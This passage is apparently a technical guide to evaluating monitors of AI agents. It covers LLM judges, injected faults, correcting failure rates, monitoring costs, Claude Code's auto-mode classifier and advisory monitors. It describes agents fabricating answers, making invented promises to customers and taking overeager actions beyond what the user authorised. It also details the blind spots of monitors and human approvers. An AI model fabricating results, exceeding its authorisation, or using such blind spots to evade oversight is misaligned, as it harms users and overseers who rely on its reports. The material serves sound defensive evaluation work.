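Mohammadi computed Δ from the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean runs. For the reply-only judge, subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives 0.28, well above its Δ of 0.16. The judge flagged 23 of 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of 66 that the agent correctly passed to a human. Some faults can occur only when a refund is due, so the judge's tendency to flag refunds raised its recall. Pairing each faulty run with its parent removes this effect because both have the same task.

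Separating loud from silent faults does not solve the problem, because the flag rate still overstates how well the reply-only judge detects loud faults. The judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but its Δ was only +0.39 and +0.05, respectively. More than half of its flags on loud faults were on runs with the same reply as the clean parent.

The 8B judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and every clean run, so its flags were useless for telling the two apart. It would still have looked excellent in a test that contained only faulty runs. It did name the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

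The 14B step judge's main weakness was invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, about a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Its score for this fault therefore depends on how often the voucher sentence appears, and a better test would use many more wordings. Taking a majority vote didn't help, because in 32 of the 42 runs it missed, none of the three samples flagged the invented sentence.

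The eight rules caught every instance of four faults and no instance of the other two. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the exact order of calls in the script. It caught all 50 runs with a repeated order lookup and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. In some of these runs the agent had skipped a check, but in others it had only repeated a harmless call. Clean runs that all follow one script can't reveal this kind of false alarm.

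### Separating the view from the instruction

The two 14B judges differ in both their instructions and what they read. To separate these effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations. The test included the missing parents, which brought the number of clean runs to 141.

| View | Instruction | False alarms | Δ when the reply is unchanged | Δ when the reply is changed |
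|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Whole run | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Whole run | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When the judge could not see the agent's steps, telling it to check each one did not help it catch failures that left the reply unchanged. When it could see them, it caught every unauthorised or incorrect refund, even when told to judge only the reply. The instruction to check each step helped it catch repeated order lookups and invented product codes. Neither instruction made it reliably catch invented promises.

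Between the two experiments, Mohammadi also updated the software that runs the model. With the same weights and prompt, the reply-only judge flagged 23 of the original 100 clean runs instead of 33. Its recall on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero. The judge could not detect these faults before or after the update, but an evaluator who tracked only recall might have concluded that it had become worse at detecting them.

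### The same test on medical records

Ghafouri inserted 416 faults of eight types into clean runs, including wrong patients, tenfold dosing errors and skipped laboratory checks. When six judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the clean runs and could not distinguish them from faulty runs whose answers were unchanged. When the judges saw the full run, their average Δ was 0.75.

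The tool results were especially important, raising Δ by 0.39 compared with the calls alone. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced Δ by 0.18 for runs where the agent reported a value that contradicted the medical record. These contradictions were the hardest faults to detect, with a Δ of only 0.45 on the full run. Like the invented promises at the refund desk, they concern what the agent says more than what it does. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for passing a run and found nine that mentioned the contradiction but still called the run safe.

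The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks. The program that checks the steps caught 71% of all faults, and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Flagging a run when either the program or the majority vote flagged it raised detection to 97%. The clean parent runs had all passed this program, so the test cannot measure how often the program raises false alarms.

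### Precision when failures are rare

Faulty runs make up three quarters of Mohammadi's test set. To estimate precision at a more realistic rate, let π be the share of bad runs, s the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Then

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, so π = 5%. The reply-only judge would flag about 31 bad runs and 314 good ones, for a precision of 0.09. At its observed false-alarm rate of zero, the step judge would flag about 43 bad runs and no good ones, for a precision of 1.00.

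But with only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. At that rate, the step judge would flag 34 good runs as well as the 43 bad ones, for a precision of 55%. To rule out a precision below about 90% at this recall, the test would need roughly 740 clean runs with no false alarms.

Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest medical judge's flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

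False alarms also inflate the failure rate a monitor reports. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of successful runs, it will report a failure rate of about 6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same problem in content moderation, where false alarms account for most of the error when violations are rare.

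### Correcting the reported failure rate

If the monitor's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula. This formula was developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It uses sensitivity s, which is another name for recall, and specificity c, the share of good runs that the monitor passes. The share of runs that the monitor flags is

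p = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true rate is

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 33%.

As a check, if 333 of 1,000 runs are bad, the monitor flags about 67 of the bad runs and 33 of the 667 good ones, or 100 in total.

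These figures come from an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, who studied the food-ordering agent. They did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure is the share of recurring defect patterns caught, not the share of bad conversations caught. With a specificity of 1.00, the same formula gives 50%, so 33% is not a reliable estimate for their agent.

The correction cannot help if the monitor reports no failures. With p = 0, the numerator is c − 1, which is at most zero, so the estimate cannot be positive for any monitor with s + c above 1. In the example above, it would be −33%. A gate that never flags anything, such as the food-ordering gate, has s = 0 and c = 1, so the formula gives 0/0. Finding the true rate then requires evidence from outside the gate, such as human review.

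The correction is also unreliable when s + c − 1 is small, meaning that the monitor flags bad runs only slightly more often than good ones. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance of the estimate. Written for failures, it is

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + π²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where n is the number of monitored runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad runs that people have labelled to measure the error rates. In the 33% example, with 1,000 monitored runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval is about 5% to 62%. Even an unlimited number of monitored runs would narrow it only to about 8% to 59%. More labels or a better monitor would help much more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the measured error rates to decide which kind needs more labels.

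With very few labels, the formula may return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates on a film dataset from only three labelled cases, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

A monitor's error rates may also differ between agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. The value of s + c − 1 was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Assuming the same error rates for both models can produce a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. Evaluators who compare two versions of an agent should therefore measure the monitor's error rates on each.

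### How well people agree on the labels

Human labels also contain errors. Two people can agree often just because most runs are good, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Two people labelled food-ordering conversations for Zhang and colleagues. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but they would be expected to agree on 74% by chance, so κ was only 0.61.

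Agreement can be lower when people must also choose the type of error. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which sorts errors into 17 categories, two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions, with a κ of 0.47. An LLM agreed with them on 88.0%. This suggests that the LLM was about as consistent with each person as they were with each other, but it doesn't show that any of the labels were correct.

Agreement between people may also depend on the length and type of run. When three people chose the critical error in each run for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), κ was 0.91 on tau2-bench but 0.67 on longer runs with more code. *TRAJDEBUG* excluded runs in which no two people chose the same step, which probably raised the lower score.

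People can agree closely when the question is narrow. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, altered tool results during live runs and asked three reviewers whether the agent had relied on the false information. The reviewers knew what was false and what evidence would disprove it. Their agreement was 0.97 on a version of kappa for several reviewers. A fourth person settled every disagreement, even when two reviewers agreed.

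This study also shows why a label should distinguish a faulty tool result from a mistake by the agent. An LLM judge given the kind of fault to look for wrongly reported that the agent had relied on false information in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had avoided using it, but in only 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge was therefore good at noticing false information but often failed to recognise that the agent had not used it.

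Detection also depended on whether the run contained evidence contradicting the false information the agent used. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, detected 93% of cases in which the agent relied on false information after such evidence had appeared, but only 9% when it never appeared. A test should report these cases separately.

### Injected faults and natural failures

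Injecting a fault may leave clues that make it easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word classifier on 163 failed runs, 108 with injected errors and 55 with natural ones. The classifier read one turn at a time, so it could not compare steps.

| Method | Correct turn, injected errors | Correct turn, natural failures | Correct turn, all runs |
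|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix of injected and natural failures. The classifier would score higher if more of the failures were injected, and GPT-4.1 would score higher if more were natural. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the set was injected while most natural failures came from other kinds of task.

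In another dataset that Xu and Gao examined, the injection process removed the agent's written reasoning from every step after the error. Choosing the last step that still had reasoning identified the error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges trained on this dataset scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions for using injected faults as evidence:

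- The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
- No trivial rule can find it from traces of the injection process.
- Faulty and clean runs are otherwise similar.
- The labels do not depend on the output of any detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

Neither of the researchers' own datasets of injected faults met all five conditions. In one, the injection broke a pattern present in every clean run, so a simple rule could find every fault. The researchers could not establish whether the other met the first three conditions. Neither dataset had passed human validation, so they did not use them to support their main results.

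Even a realistic injected fault may be uncommon in practice. *DataTrace* (2026) compared 258 runs that had faults injected into data pipelines to 60 runs based on ten real incidents. The two sets had no fault types in common (total variation distance 1.0). Almost all the real incidents were logical mistakes that caused no explicit error, while many injected faults affected the structure of the data.

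In Mohammadi's study, the natural failures also differed from the injected ones. When the 14B model ran the refund desk itself, the rules or outcome check found failures in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the injected runs always ended with the agent promising to get back to the customer. The rules could not detect wrong tool choices or invented promises, so the runs may have contained other failures.

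Natural runs can also confirm that an injected fault is worth testing. Ghafouri's program flagged nine of 587 unedited medical runs that the benchmark had accepted. In each, the agent correctly decided not to place an order but never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. These omissions resemble the skipped checks that Ghafouri injected.

A test should include natural failures and report them separately from injected ones. To estimate recall on natural failures, people need to label a random sample of runs, including runs the monitor passed. They should label the runs without seeing the monitor's verdicts, which could influence them. If 1% of runs fail, they would need to label about 10,000 runs to find 100 failures. Injection can produce 100 examples of a rare fault from far fewer clean runs.

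## Fitting monitors into an evaluation pipeline

People can't label every run, and having a large model reread each transcript after every message is expensive. Evaluators can instead run cheap checks on every transcript and use large models or people where those checks are weakest. Which methods they combine depends on what each one catches, what it costs, and what happens after an alarm.

### Five layers and how they combine

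| Layer | What it adds | Main cost | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks on every call | Catches impossible results before the agent uses them, such as a refund of −$72.00 | Very little computation, but someone has to maintain the rules | The tools already reject such values |
| State record through the run | Connects distant steps, such as a refund and a missing eligibility check | Rules for each policy, and often an LLM to interpret the user's messages | No rule depends on earlier steps, and users never change their requests |
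| LLM reader on selected runs | Finds problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a report that overstates the work | Tokens for the whole transcript | It flags faulty runs about as often as their clean parents |
| Environment check at the end | Establishes what actually changed, such as whether the refund arrived | Read access, and waiting time if effects are delayed | The agent only answers questions and changes nothing |
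| Human review of a sample | Shows what the other layers miss | Reviewers' time | Hard to justify dropping, but the sample can shrink while the agent, tools and tasks stay the same |

In a test environment, it is often best to check the final state first, because the evaluator controls the database and can read it after every run. The evaluator can then use the LLM reader mainly on runs that pass, since an agent can reach the correct final state even if it skipped a step or told the customer something false.

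Two layers can combine in opposite ways. If an alarm from either one flags the run, the pair catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. If the second layer reads only what the first has flagged, and both must agree, the pair raises fewer false alarms but misses more. For two monitors with recalls s₁ and s₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, whose errors are independent, the combined rates are:

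| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Two monitors with 80% recall and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one flags | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | 96% recall, 9.75% false alarms |
| Both must flag | s₁s₂ | f₁f₂ | 64% recall, 0.25% false alarms |

Monitors' errors are seldom independent in practice. Two judges that read only the final reply will both miss a skipped check that leaves the reply unchanged, so the second judge adds little. A monitor that reads different evidence usually adds more. The evaluator should measure the monitors' combined error rate on labelled runs, because multiplying their separate rates can give a badly wrong answer.

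If the LLM reader receives only runs that a code check has flagged, it can't find failures in the runs that the check missed. The pipeline should therefore also send it runs with irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest.

### What reading a transcript costs

Pramod and colleagues write the cost of monitoring one run as

cost = κ_in × (tokens read) + κ_out × N_s × (tokens written),

where κ_in and κ_out are the prices of an input and an output token, and N_s is the number of samples the monitor averages for each score. Both token counts are sums over all the points at which the monitor gives a score.

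Suppose a run has N messages of ℓ tokens each and the monitor scores every message. A local monitor reads each message once, which makes Nℓ tokens. A monitor that rereads the prefix, meaning everything up to the current message, reads ℓ tokens at the first message, 2ℓ at the second and so on:

ℓ(1 + 2 + … + N) = ℓN(N + 1)/2.

A monitor that reads each message together with a record of r tokens reads N(ℓ + r). For 60 messages of 500 tokens and a 300-token record, the totals are:

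- local monitor: 60 × 500 = 30,000 tokens
- prefix monitor: 500 × 60 × 61 / 2 = 915,000 tokens
- monitor with a record: 60 × (500 + 300) = 48,000 tokens

A run of 120 messages would double the first and last figures but nearly quadruple the prefix monitor's, to 3.63 million.

Prompt caching narrows this gap. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a stored prefix lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no extra cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the normal input price, and cache reads at 0.1 times that price on most models and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1.

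In the example, the prefix monitor writes each of the 30,000 tokens to the cache once and reads 885,000 tokens from it. This costs as much as

1.25 × 30,000 + 0.1 × 885,000 = 126,000

ordinary input tokens, or about 60,000 at Fable 5.1's lower rate. Without caching, the prefix monitor costs 19 times as much as the monitor with a record. With caching, it costs 2.6 times as much at the usual rate and 1.2 times at the lower one.

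The record may even cost more than the cached prefix monitor if an LLM rewrites it in full after every message. The rewrites would produce 18,000 output tokens, which cost as much as 90,000 input tokens because Anthropic charges five times as much for output. That would bring the total to the equivalent of 138,000 input tokens, compared with 126,000 for the cached prefix monitor. Updating the record with code, or letting the model edit single fields, avoids most of the added cost.

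The next table converts the token counts into dollars for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 per million input tokens. It leaves out the cost of the monitor's instructions and output.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, at every message | 30,000 | $0.06 | No saving |
| Current message and record, at every message | 48,000 | $0.10 | No saving |
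| Prefix, at every message | 915,000 | $1.83 | $0.25 |
| Prefix, at every tenth message | 105,000 | $0.21 | $0.09 |
| Whole transcript, once at the end | 30,000 | $0.06 | No saving |

Instructions can take up more of a local monitor's input than the transcript does, because they are repeated for every score. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, 60 scores add 60,000 tokens, twice as many as the transcript contributes. Caching helps only if the repeated text is long enough, and the minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens across Anthropic's models.

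### When caching fails

The saving disappears if anything near the start of the monitor's prompt changes between scores, such as a timestamp or an updated record, so text that changes should come after the transcript. It also disappears if the agent takes longer than five minutes between messages. If the cache expired before every score, the prefix monitor would cost 25% more than without caching, because all 915,000 tokens would be charged at the writing price. Writing to Anthropic's hour-long cache costs twice the input price, which would bring the example's cost to the equivalent of 148,500 input tokens.

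*Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports how caching and history length affect the cost of running an agent through a 60-step chain. With the full history and no caching, the run cost $2.03. In one test with a badly placed cache marker, the agent reused nothing and the run cost $2.06, but a better layout reduced the cost to $0.37. With a shortened history, the run cost $0.74 without caching and $0.66 with it. The saving was small because the provider had to reprocess the shortened text each time it was refreshed.

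A monitor that shortens its history partway through a run faces the same trade-off. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Removing B tokens saves cB on each of the R remaining requests, where c is the price of a cached token relative to a normal one. But the S tokens after the removed passage lose their place in the cache once, at an extra cost of (1 − c)S. Removal pays if

cBR > (1 − c)S.

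With c = 0.1, removing a 5,000-token tool result that has 10,000 tokens after it saves money only if more than 18 requests remain. It would be better to shorten the result when it first arrives, before anything follows it.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching reduced the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% across three providers. Costs still grow with length, because every token in the history adds a small charge to each request. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined two sets of agent runs. As the context grew, cache reads rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one set and from 30% to 73% in the other.

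### Scoring less often and writing less

Scoring every tenth message reduces the prefix monitor's reading from 915,000 tokens to 105,000, even without caching. But a flag may then be as many as nine messages late. In the hidden-instruction runs of Pramod and colleagues, the median window for a timely flag was only two messages, so most flags would miss it.

It is usually better to score just before actions that are hard to reverse. If the 60-message run had four such calls, at messages 15, 30, 45 and 60, a prefix monitor would read 75,000 tokens in total and could still block each call. If the monitor only judges finished runs, one reading at the end is enough. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait for batch processing, which would cut the cost of that reading to about $0.03.

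A monitor's output can cost more than its input if it writes long explanations. Pramod and colleagues compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning on split requests. With one prompt, reasoning raised Gemma's output from 241 to 16,727 tokens per run. At Anthropic's ratio of output to input prices, that much output would cost as much as about 84,000 input tokens. Across four kinds of prompt, reasoning raised Gemma's AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 but lowered Qwen3.6's by 0.004 to 0.024. An evaluator should check that reasoning improves the chosen monitor before paying for it at every message.

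### A two-stage monitor in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, an LLM-based classifier decides instead.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier works in two stages:

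1. It reads the session and answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the first answer is "block", the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides.

Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second stage can read almost its entire prompt from the cache. Sending the flagged action to a different model would lose this saving. *TurnCost* (2026) explains that a new model shares no cached prefix with the old one and must process the whole history from the start.

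As first described, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments that an action was safe could not affect the classifier's decision. It removed tool results mainly because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

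Tests supported this choice of view. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. With the chosen view, however, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found an identifier in a tool result or made it up.

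In the refund problem, a monitor given only the customer's messages and the agent's calls could detect that the customer had switched to the toaster and that the agent had never checked the toaster's eligibility. It could not check the $72.00, because the prices and the fee appear only in tool results.

Anthropic measured the error rates of each stage on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions allowed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks allowed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
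|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions the first had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user.

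Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it checks 100 of them would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors were independent. Claude Code therefore tells the agent why an action was blocked, so the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

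### Comparing the classifier with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session in a test environment, each tester received one approval request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

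The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have paid less attention than they would have at work. The comparison also measures only the dangerous commands caught, not the harmless ones blocked. It is strong evidence against relying on people to approve a long stream of mostly harmless requests, but much weaker evidence about how well a reviewer does with time to read a few selected transcripts.

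Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After changes of this kind, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. So giving a monitor selected facts from a trusted source can improve it without exposing it to every tool result.

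### What an alarm should do

| Response | Effect on the run | Cost of a false alarm | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the problem | None | A reviewer's time | Measuring an agent or testing a new monitor |
| Fail the run | Changes its score afterwards | A good run counts as a failure | Reliable checks, such as a wrong amount in the database |
| Advise the agent | The agent may change its plan | The agent may abandon correct work | Mistakes that the agent can still repair |
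| Block the call or stop the run | The action does not take place | Correct work is delayed or lost | Actions that are harmful and hard to reverse |

The designer has to connect each kind of alarm to one of these responses, or the alarm will have no effect, as with the food-ordering gate that did not use its judge's notes. Advice works best when the agent has a way to act on it, such as another tool that can do the same job.

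In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested a monitor that gives advice during a run. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected faults such as timeouts, denied permissions and truncated data. One agent received only half of a table's rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The researchers call a wrong or unsupported answer like this a fabrication, as distinct from an honest failure, in which the agent admits that it has no answer.

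Their monitor has two parts. Once an error appears in the run, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, reviews each further step and can send the agent up to five corrections. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor also checks the answer as follows:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
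3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. This takes place before any objection from the first check, so that a correct total does not count as invented.
4. An LLM checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

An objection comes with advice, and the agent can revise its answer once. The results below cover 2,100 runs in each condition.

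| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Full monitor without the LLM check of the final answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The code checks replaced an earlier monitor that asked an LLM whether the answer was fabricated. Of the earlier monitor's 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. The newer monitor still objected to some correct answers because it sometimes misinterpreted the task when recalculating.

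The monitor helped little with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncated data arrives without an error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. If an agent correctly calculates a total from half the rows, that total also matches the rows it received. Step reviews alone added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Without a monitor, a short instruction not to invent values reduced overall fabrication to 13.7%. This achieved more than half of the full monitor's reduction but didn't raise the share of correct answers.

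### Why intervention changes the measurement

When a monitor advises the agent, the score measures their combined performance. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in 62.9% of runs without the monitor, and Llama 3.1 70B in 33.0%. With the monitor, Haiku fell to about 57% and Llama rose to about 55%. The gap between the models shrank from 30 points to about two, and an evaluator who saw only the scores with the monitor would conclude that the models were almost equally capable.

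Intervention also hides the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor blocks a refund, the final database can't show whether the refund would have been correct. If it sends advice and the run succeeds, the agent might have succeeded anyway. The advice also becomes part of the transcript, so later steps no longer show how the agent behaves on its own.

The monitor should record its alarms without acting on them when the evaluator is measuring the agent alone. The evaluator can then repeat the same tasks with the monitor active to measure the benefit of intervention, and report both results. The second result is more relevant if the agent will always run with that monitor in deployment.

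When a test involves real accounts or outside systems, the monitor has to block dangerous actions even if doing so compromises the measurement. The evaluator should report the blocked runs separately. Counting them all as failures would hold the monitor's false alarms against the agent, while leaving them out would make the agent look safer than it is.

### Transcripts too long to read

Some runs are so long that even an expert with the whole transcript can't easily find the important part. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool for such runs, developed at the UK AI Security Institute with the company Meridian Labs. Transect is built on Inspect Scout, Meridian Labs' library for searching and classifying agent transcripts. Inspect Scout provides a common format for transcripts, runs programs called scanners that extract or label something in them, and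 stores the results. Transect comes with its own scanners, lets analysts add more, and puts the results on a common timeline.

Transect uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners need no LLM and copy facts already in the log, such as token use, messages from a human operator, or the points where the system compressed the agent's context. Judged scanners use an LLM to assign each part of the run to a category the analyst has defined. In the finished report, a reviewer can click from a label or event to the turns it came from, where each model output counts as one turn.

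The demonstration used one run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a machine-learning method and write a paper about it. The main agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator. The sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens.

The timeline showed a long technical set-up, then building and testing, and finally a lot of writing and self-review. Writing and self-review accounted for about three quarters of the tokens used for new work. The judged scanner labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

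This last figure may reflect the categories as much as the agent. The scanner had to give each output one main label, so it may have missed ideas that appeared in the middle of other work. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the agent and the judge, so it might have the same blind spots in both roles. The judge labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 81.7% of outputs, but this consistency does not show that the labels were right.

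An analyst can choose the categories, judge model, passage length and statistics, and different reasonable choices may lead to different conclusions. Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the categories before analysing runs that will be compared. They also include an option for activities that fit none of the categories, because forced choices can be consistently wrong. Transect stores the definitions and every judgment, and its tools can test whether renaming a category changes the results.

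These records show which choices an analyst made, but those choices may still be wrong. When a task has several attempts and the analyst does not choose among them, Transect selects the earliest successful one by default, which matters to anyone looking for failures.

Checking an agent's work against an outside source can give firmer evidence than labels. The researchers looked up the references in the agent's paper and in a human-written paper on the same problem. They could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. Failing to find a reference doesn't prove that the agent invented it, but it gives a reviewer a specific item to check.

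### Choosing runs for people to review

Estimating recall requires labels for both flagged and unflagged runs. The evaluator can sample the two groups separately instead of drawing one random sample from all runs, then label a known share of each group and scale each result up to the full group.

Suppose a monitor flags 400 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged runs and find 60 failures, which suggests about 240 failures among all 400. They also read 300 of the 9,600 unflagged runs and find 3 failures, which suggests another 96. The monitor's estimated recall is

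240 / (240 + 96) = 71%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three failures found among the unflagged runs. The 95% interval for the failure rate in unflagged runs is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 277 missed failures. Recall could therefore be between 46% and 92%, even if the figure of 240 caught failures were exact. Reading more unflagged runs would narrow this range much more than reading more flagged ones.

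Reviewers miss failures too, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as requests accumulated. Short review sessions may help. An evaluator can also add a few runs with known faults to the reviewers' queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.
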